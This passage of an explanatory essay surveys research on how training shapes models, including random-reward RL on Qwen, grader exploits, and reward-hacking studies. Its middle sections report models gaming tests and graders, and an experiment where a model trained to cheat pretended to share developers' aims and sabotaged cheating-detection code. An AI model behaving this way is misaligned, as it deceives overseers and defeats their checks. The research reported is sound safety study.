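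The clipping account also leaves a gap in explaining whole answers. The one-sided protection applies to tokens with probabilities above 83%, but whether an answer uses code may depend on a few early tokens with much lower probabilities. Shao and colleagues found that clipping raised the probabilities of the tokens in the training answers, which supports the general idea but doesn't establish what happens at those early tokens.

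Chen and colleagues argue that clipping doesn't cause the gains. They derive a limit on the size of the clipping correction and conclude that the correction gives no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's outputs more deterministic, but this alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another model from Alibaba, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematical models.

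Both sides describe clipping as concentrating the model on what it already tends to do, but they disagree about whether this concentration causes the improvement. Greater confidence in the answers the model already prefers helps only if those answers are good.

### Answers the model may have memorised

Wu and colleagues think that clipping amplified the recall of memorised solutions rather than code reasoning. Qwen's pre-training text came from the web, where the problems in MATH-500 and their solutions have been available for years. To test whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised them, they gave it the first 60% of each problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

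Given the opening of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama3.1-8B could complete any problem from its first 60%.

This strongly suggests that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. To test whether this explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, each a long expression with 5 or 10 steps. Training on them with accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

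This experiment changes the reward and the model's confidence as well as the chance to memorise. The accurate reward measured how close an answer was to the correct number, because exact answers with many decimals were too rare for a reward of 1 or 0 to be useful. The model was also less confident on these problems. Wu and colleagues give 50% as a typical token probability in the 10-step problems, which is too low for clipping's one-sided protection. The clipping account would therefore also predict little improvement, even if memorisation played no part.

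Some of the apparent learning on MATH-500 may be adjustment to a chat format rather than better mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored considerably lower when the questions were in a chat format, which its pre-training hadn't prepared it for. Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement from training only brought the model back to the level it reached without that format.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with uninformative rewards. On MATH-500, training with wrong labels made the correct answers more predictable to the model but the text as a whole less predictable. They then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and found an important step around layers 18 to 20. They could strengthen or weaken the improvement on memorised problems by scaling particular neurons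 in those layers. They found no comparable pattern in Llama.

However, Yan and colleagues classed a problem as "memorised" for these tests if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. A problem could also meet this condition because the model had started using a better method. Performance on LiveMathBench improved only slightly, which is some evidence against this explanation. The model improved on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to better formatting and to skills the model already had.

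### Same answers, same coin tosses, different results

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how good the model already is. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so fewer of them get rewarded when a coin toss decides the reward. Training on random rewards should therefore harm the model less and leave more room for improvement.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, held this factor constant in an experiment on two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pre-training on a broad mixture of mostly web text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused material. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs per combination,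 giving both checkpoints the same answers and the same random rewards.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Mean gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, the coin rewarded the same wrong answers for both checkpoints. The later checkpoint still gained more, so the number of rewarded mistakes can't explain the difference. It was also stronger at the start, so broader strength may matter, but a test score is a poor measure of that. Two other checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the problems, but after training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% at best and the other 55%.

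The best scores in the table make the gains look more reliable than they were. One run of the later checkpoint reached 80%, but that checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average from the earlier one's answers. When Mao and colleagues tried ordinary training with random rewards on twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

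The effect of correct rewards also depended on how much pre-training the model had already had. Early in pre-training, after 34 billion tokens, they raised the score by an average of 0.4 points. At the end of pre-training, the same rewards raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5% to 82%. It is true that the model in the second case learned arithmetic because correct answers earned reward, but this doesn't explain why the same rewards had almost no effect in the first.

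One experiment in the paper replaced the questions with random tokens. Some prompts still contained an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and write the answer on a marked line. Training with random rewards on these prompts raised a model's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout training. The prompts contained no question whose answer the model could have remembered, so the training probably strengthened a general way of responding to instructions about mathematics. Mao and colleagues accept that this change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing tokens.

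Memorised questions are unlikely to explain every case, because Mao and colleagues got their results on newly generated problems. The later checkpoint may still have been trained on many similar problems in its task-focused text, and so have learned this type of problem without having seen the answers.

By October 2026, none of the three accounts covered all the results. The evidence for memorisation is strong for Qwen's mathematical models on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues still disagree with Shao and colleagues about clipping, and model strength doesn't explain why identical answers and rewards had different effects. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation and say that large gains on Qwen can arise without "genuine capability improvements". In their summary for the 2026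 ICML conference, they recommend that researchers routinely include uninformative rewards as a control, and the version of *Spurious Rewards* presented there again warns against relying on a single model family.

### Grader errors that only some models exploit

Real graders are rarely random, but they do make mistakes, and a model's habits affect which mistakes matter. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders. They describe a grader's reliability with

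J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers it rejects. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, so its J is 0.

If the errors are random, theory predicts that a positive J slows learning without changing its direction. Qwen2.5-7B fits this prediction well. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2, and the model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, at a J of 0.4. In the same study, reversing 50% of the rewards led to no learning, so uninformative rewards do not always improve a model.

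Grader errors are more dangerous when the model can trigger them. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python". By the end, only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. With a similar fault, triggered by opening an answer with "Certainly", 64.3% were correct. When a fault worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

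The damage depended on the product of how much reward the trigger gained and how often the model produced it before training. Suppose a trigger adds 0.5 to the average reward of an answer. With the same faulty grader, the product is 0.05 for a model that uses the trigger in 10% of its answers and 0.0005 for one that uses it in 0.1%.

Chance also affects what a reward teaches. Gupta and Joshi report another experiment in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. Ten training runs used the same set-up with different random seeds, and five of them collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

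### Honest answers that taught gaming

In these examples the grader was random or faulty. In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner asked whether a model could learn specification gaming from entirely correct labels.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, programming problems with test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test. To pass it, the model had to write a special case for that particular input. The experiment then had three steps:

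1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, because otherwise it would get no reward. With this prompt, it gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any gaming that remained. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the honest answers without the encouraging system prompt, so the answers now appeared to be replies to an ordinary request.

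The researchers called this change of prompt re-contextualization. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same answers but kept the encouraging prompt. They then gave both copies new problems of the same kind. The copy trained with the encouraging prompt gamed the tests less than before, as one would expect after training on honest solutions, but the copy trained without it gamed them more.

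The rise was almost as large as that from ordinary training on answers that all gamed the tests. The similarity is less striking because the ordinary training included the prompt encouraging gaming. As a commenter pointed out, a model trained that way may mainly learn to game the tests when the prompt encourages it. A fairer comparison is between training on gaming answers and training on honest answers, with the prompt removed from both. In that comparison, the gaming answers produced more gaming.

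Among other models trained on the same 146 answers, gaming increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed the tests before training. In every model, removing the prompt still led to more gaming than keeping it. Plausibly, the honest solutions discouraged gaming, the accompanying text encouraged it, and the net effect depended on how much the model had gamed before training.

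The accompanying text was the model's written reasoning. It mentioned test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, where the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, the reasoning raised the option of adding "a simple conditional structure" to get around the wrong test, then settled on writing the correct program first. The final program was honest, but fine-tuning on the example also trained the model to consider the trick. Of ten examples drawn at random, however, the researchers judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

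The filter missed a little gaming, so one could object that it missed more. The researchers found two or three special-cased solutions that the language model judging the answers had passed. They removed these by hand and also searched the reasoning for suspicious words. With only 146 examples, such a check can be fairly thorough. They had also seen the effect earlier in a version with multiple-choice answers, where a program could recognise gaming without a judge.

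Another objection is that filtering may bias which problems remain. If gaming is unnatural on some problems, the honest answers to those may be the ones in which the model talked about gaming and then had no opportunity to do it. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, so they could often find an honest one even where gaming was common, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

A model can also pass on a trait, especially to another copy of itself, through text that appears unrelated to that trait. This may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers. It is unlikely to explain everything, because the answers also affected other models and half of the answers openly discussed the tests. The researchers said their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models game tests.

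### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Turner saw the result as support for his view that training reinforces the computations that lead to a reward, including the model's reasons for acting. But it is easy to confuse the claim that training on an answer reinforces the reasoning written in it with the claim that training reinforces the internal computation that originally produced the answer.

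The first follows almost directly from the loss. The written reasoning is part of the target text, so the update raises the probability of every token in it, including those about passing tests. This also happens in reinforcement learning when every token of an answer gets the same positive advantage, even if the final program is honest.

The second claim is less certain. An update can also strengthen weights that did nothing to produce the output, as happened in the earlier two-weight network. A commenter on the experiment distinguished the two claims and thought the first was more strongly true, but still expected the second to hold to a large extent.

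The experiment is a poor test of the second claim because the model wrote its answers with an instruction to pass the tests, then trained on them without it. Part of the computation that produced the answers responded to that instruction, so the update had to make the talk about tests likely through different computation, starting from an ordinary prompt. Later parts of the reasoning may still have used the same computation both times, because they continued from the same earlier words.

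Training on the final programs alone would help show whether the written reasoning is responsible for the increase in gaming. If gaming still increased, something in the programs themselves must carry the tendency. Azarbal agreed that this experiment would be valuable, as would one that rewrote the reasoning before training.

### Giving permission during training

If removing an encouraging prompt before training makes gaming spread, adding one might keep it from spreading. Two groups tested this idea in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. Wichers and colleagues took training examples in which a program works only on the given tests, and changed the prompts to ask explicitly for such a program. Models trained this way gamed less when later given ordinary requests. Across four settings, they still learned most of the skills the training was supposed to teach.

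Tan and colleagues showed how selective the method can be. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the sentence was absent. The added sentence changed which parts of the answers became general habits, even though the target answers were the same with and without it.

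Tan and colleagues suggest that the added sentence makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training needs to change the model less. As a rough illustration, suppose a single logit controls whether a model games a test, and training raises the rate of gaming from 10% to 99%. The logit has to rise by about 6.8. If an instruction to game the test has already raised the rate to 90%, the logit has to rise by only about 2.4. This smaller change has less effect on other prompts through shared weights, and some of it will be in weights that respond to the instruction.

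This also fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues that instructions which made a model misbehave more strongly before training were better at preventing the misbehaviour from spreading afterwards. If the model ignores an instruction, training still has to change its behaviour as much as it would have without the instruction.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning, where gaming had more serious consequences. They first taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work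 on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

The graders had never rewarded sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the model had learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so that training it to cheat also strengthened those behaviours. They tested this by adding a line to the system prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

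A smaller amount of learning alone doesn't easily explain that result, since both versions ended up cheating almost all the time. The meaning of the behaviour seems to matter too. A model that has been told it may cheat is following instructions when it does, whereas its pre-training text associates cheating without permission with dishonesty. Both explanations could be right, because a permissive prompt can make cheating more likely at the start and also change what the model associates with cheating.

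The method doesn't fix the faulty grader, and developers need to know roughly which behaviour to mention. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their model information about cheating in advance and chose environments where cheating was possible, so their figures don't show how often ordinary training would cause such misconduct. Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and others later reversed re-contextualization to reduce gaming. They had models write answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the models on those answers under prompts that permitted it. In their experiments, this reduced special-casing, lying to users and flattery without any change to the grader.

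## Why one objective can produce many internal mechanisms

In those experiments, habits from earlier training affected what the models learned from a reward. But even without earlier training, more than one internal mechanism can satisfy the same objective. A network with two weights and one training example is enough to show this.

### Two weights that must add up to 2

Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the target 2, so the squared error is

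L = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Any two weights that add up to 2 give zero loss. The derivative of the loss is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for both weights, so every update changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Gradient descent therefore ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2, 0) if it starts from (1, −1).

The weights have the same sum in both runs at every step, so the loss curves are identical. But on the input (1, 0), which never occurred in training, the network with weights (1, 1) outputs 1 and the network with weights (2, 0) outputs 2. Both runs used the same objective, data and learning rule, so the difference must come from the initial weights.

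This is a case of underdetermination, in which many different networks can score equally well on the same objective and training data. More data can reduce it. If the engineer adds a second example, with input (1, 0) and target 1, only the weights (1, 1) have zero loss. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, also helps. It shrinks the difference between w₁ and w₂, which the loss doesn't restore, so the network ends up close to (1, 1) wherever it starts.

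### Strong patterns first

For most networks, nobody can solve the equations that describe training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved them for some deep linear networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums. A single layer could compute anything such a network can, but training is still complicated because each weight's update depends on the weights in the other layers.

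The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The weight a leads into the hidden unit and b leads out of it, so the network multiplies its input by ab. If the data call for multiplying by s, the weights change according to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The product ab approaches s, while a² − b² never changes. With s = 2, a network that starts with small equal weights ends at a = b = 1.41. One that starts at a = 1.73 and b = 0 ends at a = 2 and b = 1.

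Both networks double every number, so a researcher can't distinguish them by testing inputs, as they could with the networks at (1, 1) and (2, 0). But they can distinguish them by changing the hidden unit's activation. Adding 1 to it raises the output by 1.41 in one network and by 1 in the other.

In a larger network, Saxe and colleagues break down the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with its own strength s. Suppose a network is learning the properties of living things. A strong pattern might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights have a suitable form, the patterns don't interfere with each other. When a = b, the product u = ab for each pattern follows

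u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is its starting value. The curve stays almost flat, rises steeply and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong patterns first.

For example, suppose two patterns with strengths 3 and 1 both start at 0.001. The stronger one is half learned after 1.33τ, when the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final strength. The weaker one is half learned after 3.45τ. If training stops between these times, the network identifies a trout as an animal but confuses it with a bird, although the objective penalised both kinds of mistake from the beginning. A hidden layer with too few units has a similar effect, because the network then learns only the strongest patterns.

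Later work, such as *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), used deep linear networks to model how people acquire concepts. How far the results apply to ordinary networks is less certain. A nonlinear network that Saxe and colleagues trained on the same task followed similar curves, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

### Adding numbers on a circle

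Researchers can sometimes work out the mechanism of a small nonlinear network by analysing it after training. Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, has become a standard test case. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, to add on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

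The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After around 10,000 updates, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. By analysing the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that the final network adds a and b as follows:

1. It places each number on a circle, as a cosine and a sine: cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and likewise for b. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
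2. It multiplies these values and combines the products to get the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.
4. It does this for five frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit of each answer.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.866 and 1. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.866 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the position of 1 o'clock. In step 3, the answer 1 scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87 and the answer 7 scores −1.

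Several frequencies are useful because a single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. A wrong answer next to the right one on one circle is usually further away on the others, so adding the scores widens the gap between them.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the activations that carry the five sines and cosines to the output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

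They then used the five frequencies to trace how the mechanism formed. For the first 1,400 updates, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, but the loss on both training and test pairs stayed flat. It lost the memorised answers only between 9,400 and 14,000, when its test loss suddenly fell.

So the network largely replaced one mechanism with another while its training loss barely changed. Both mechanisms fit the training pairs, but the one that uses circles needs smaller weights, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay pushed the network towards it. Without weight decay or a similar technique, their networks never generalised. The statement that a network was trained to add correctly is therefore equally true of one that memorised its examples and one that can add.

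### Adding by midpoints

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), reported that another network did the same task differently. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle, but the Pizza then finds the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, with angles measured clockwise from 12, the midpoints are:

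| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 330° and 60° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 300° and 120° | none | 0 |

All the midpoints for the answer 1 lie on one line through the centre, at 15° or on the opposite side at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. The network approximates this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The result is a logit of

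|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score for the answer c. The first factor makes the method unreliable when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For example, 10 + 4 should give 2 and 11 + 5 should give 4, but both midpoints are at the centre, so this circle alone can't distinguish the two sums.

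Zhong and colleagues used a clock with 59 hours, and their networks combined several circles to compensate for this weakness. The network that used the Pizza had constant attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one token's vector draw on the vectors of others, normally with strengths that depend on their content. When the strengths vary in this way, attention can multiply one input by another, as the Clock requires. With constant attention, a network must rely on its other layers, which can easily compute absolute values.

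When the researchers varied how much of the attention was constant, the networks switched from mostly Pizza to mostly Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more variable attention to switch. Some networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clear circles, and the researchers left the rest for later study.

Both methods can get every sum right, so the researchers used other signs to tell them apart. In the Pizza network, the logit of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, and a small change to either number's vector had almost the same effect on the logits. The Clock network showed neither pattern. When the researchers removed all but one circle from the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got no sums right at certain distances between the two numbers, as expected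 from the midpoint method. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles still got every sum right.

### A disagreement about what counts as the same method

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) challenges the idea that these networks found different algorithms. It argues that they all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number by combining several remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7 and remainder 5 when divided by 13, it must be 44. In the networks, each frequency similarly favours a group of candidate answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share.

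*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. In the layer after attention, the values that the neurons receive for a single frequency formed nearly the same flat disc in both. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity, and the researchers concluded that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally. Networks that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Because the disc is a flattened torus, the researchers regard even these networks as variants of one solution.

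This is strong evidence that the Clock and Pizza networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. But a shared disc in one layer doesn't by itself explain why the networks reacted so differently when Zhong and colleagues removed circles. Whether two networks use the same method depends partly on how closely one looks. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard algorithm for searching a network of connections, which can use different data structures. That difference matters for predicting what happens when part of the memory fails, though not for explaining why the programs find the same path.

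Results from 2026 also suggest that networks trained on clock arithmetic share a common solution. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained to multiply on a clock converts multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Such networks had appeared to use a much messier method than those that add, because researchers had analysed them with mathematical tools suited to addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, which generates images of the answers, also relies on trigonometric identities.

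### The coin at the end of the level

All these networks give correct sums in normal use, so the mechanism matters little to users. In other cases, networks that perform equally well in training behave differently when conditions change. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for which Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end.

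The coin and the right end of the level always appeared together during training, like the two inputs in the example with w₁ and w₂, and like the goal and the colour red in Turner's example. An agent that looks for the coin would therefore get the same reward as one that runs right. The reward for coins explains why the agent became good at dodging enemies, but not which way it goes when the coin is behind it.

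"It learned to run right" is only an approximate description, however. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would collect it by checking how often their agent would have hit an invisible one. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so its behaviour may have depended somewhat on both the coin and the direction. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found weaker evidence that the coin mattered. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose randomly among rightward moves. *CoinRun* suggests this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. The invisible coin seems the fairer comparison, since an agent that ignores the coin can still be good at avoiding monsters.

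More varied training levels largely solve the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin more reliably when more of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The reward rule hadn't changed, but running to the end now earned less reward than going to the coin.

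### Two networks that draw the same picture

Networks with identical outputs can still differ greatly inside, as with the networks that doubled a number. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a richer example, using small networks that draw a picture pixel by pixel. Some of the networks came from an evolutionary search, and the researchers trained others by gradient descent to produce exactly the same pictures. Every hidden unit has an activation at each point of the picture, so the researchers could display each unit's activity as an image and compare how the networks built up the result.

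The evolved networks tended to represent a picture through a few separate, reusable factors. The networks trained by gradient descent were disorganised inside, which the researchers call fractured entangled representation. If the picture is a face, changing a single weight in a well-organised network might resize both eyes, while in a fractured network it might distort one eye and part of the mouth. These differences don't affect the finished picture, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that they affect how well a network generalises and learns new things.

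The comparison shows that a network's outputs don't determine its internal structure. It is weaker evidence about how much internal structure can vary under a single objective, because the two groups of networks came from different search processes. The hypothesis that large models are fractured in this way can't be confirmed or ruled out from these small networks.

### The recipe as the explanation

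In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. But the trained network has millions of weights, and even its designers can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording therefore argue that, at least for now, we understand such a network best through its objective, architecture and learning rule.

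They support this with an argument about compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and such facts don't follow from any general principle. A network that works in the everyday world has to store many of these facts, so a short description of the network would leave out much of what makes it work. The training code can be short because the network learns these details from the data.

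Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may still find a compact language for describing trained networks. Modular addition isn't a counterexample to their argument, because it is a simple task, much like tic-tac-toe. They are also right that someone who wants to build a new network, or change how one develops, usually gets more help from the training code than from the finished weights. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, for example, the type of attention helped predict whether a network would use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

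But the explanation they defend includes much more than the objective. It also includes the architecture and learning rule, and most of the information in the network comes from the data. In the example with w₁ and w₂, the explanation would also have to include the starting point. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) recommends a similar approach but describes the link from objective, architecture and training algorithm to the resulting network as "typically not rigorous". Saxe and colleagues' formula is an exception, but it covers only a very simple kind of network.

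### Why harder tasks may leave fewer solutions

Another reply is that there are not so many solutions in practice. Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it. Two networks that solve a hard task are therefore more likely to resemble each other. This could explain why networks trained only to recognise objects develop activity similar to that in the brain's visual areas.

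The examples above are consistent with this. Adding a second training example for w₁ and w₂ left only one solution, and varying the coin's position ruled out the agents that just ran right. Modular addition is an easy task, so by this principle it should have several solutions.

Cao and Yamins developed the idea informally. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi prove a mathematical version for pairs of networks with similar layers. They distinguish two kinds of similarity. In weak alignment, taking weighted sums of one network's activations and adding constants gives the other's activations. In strong alignment, individual units match, apart from a possible rescaling.

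Weak alignment would normally allow each unit in one network to correspond to a mixture of units in the other, but the networks' nonlinear functions restrict this. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, which puts a bend in its response. Weighted sums can't remove a bend. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after these units, and later computation depends on the bends, the bends must be in the same places in both networks.

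The theorem gives a minimum for the share of units that match:

share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of units whose bends a network of that design needs to do the task equally well. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80% of the units match. In a layer with 1,000 units, the guarantee for the same task falls to 8%. Further theorems show that weak alignment in the last layer spreads back to the earlier ones, provided both networks are minimal and the task is hard enough.

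Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. Their theorems show that hard tasks can restrict mechanisms to a surprising degree. But this result depends on the networks having few spare units, which may not be true of the large networks in common use. The theorems also require some alignment to start from, even if only in the last layer. On an easy task, having few units isn't enough to guarantee the same mechanism. If the task only requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, the two solutions that use a single weight are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and on the input (1, 0) they output 2 and 0.

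### Do large models come to resemble each other?

The main claim about convergence in large models is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the original test as measuring whether different models place the same items close together. For instance, if a vision model has similar activations for photographs of a violin and a cello, a language model should have similar activations for their descriptions.

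Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks can score higher on such similarity measurements even without any real resemblance. One reason is that researchers often report the best match among many pairs of layers, and the best chance match tends to score higher when there are more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items.

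This correction removed most of the evidence that the overall arrangement of items becomes more similar across models. Models still increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the weaker hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction may have removed the evidence for overall similarity because of how it treats the maximum over layers. They consider convergence in the overall arrangement still an open question. They also note that the hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, while the original evidence showed shared neighbours, which is close to the weakest form.

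*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what they converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that models may share only the statistics of the observations they learned from, which need not amount to one underlying picture of reality.

The agreement on neighbours is good evidence that large models don't represent the world arbitrarily, but it doesn't show that they use those representations in the same way. Zhong and colleagues' two networks both placed numbers on circles but responded differently when the researchers removed some of the circles.

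Convergence would also be a weak argument for explaining a model by its objective, because the models that seem to converge include some with different objectives. If these models do develop similar representations, the structure of the data probably explains the similarity better than their objectives do.

### What a mechanism allows one to predict

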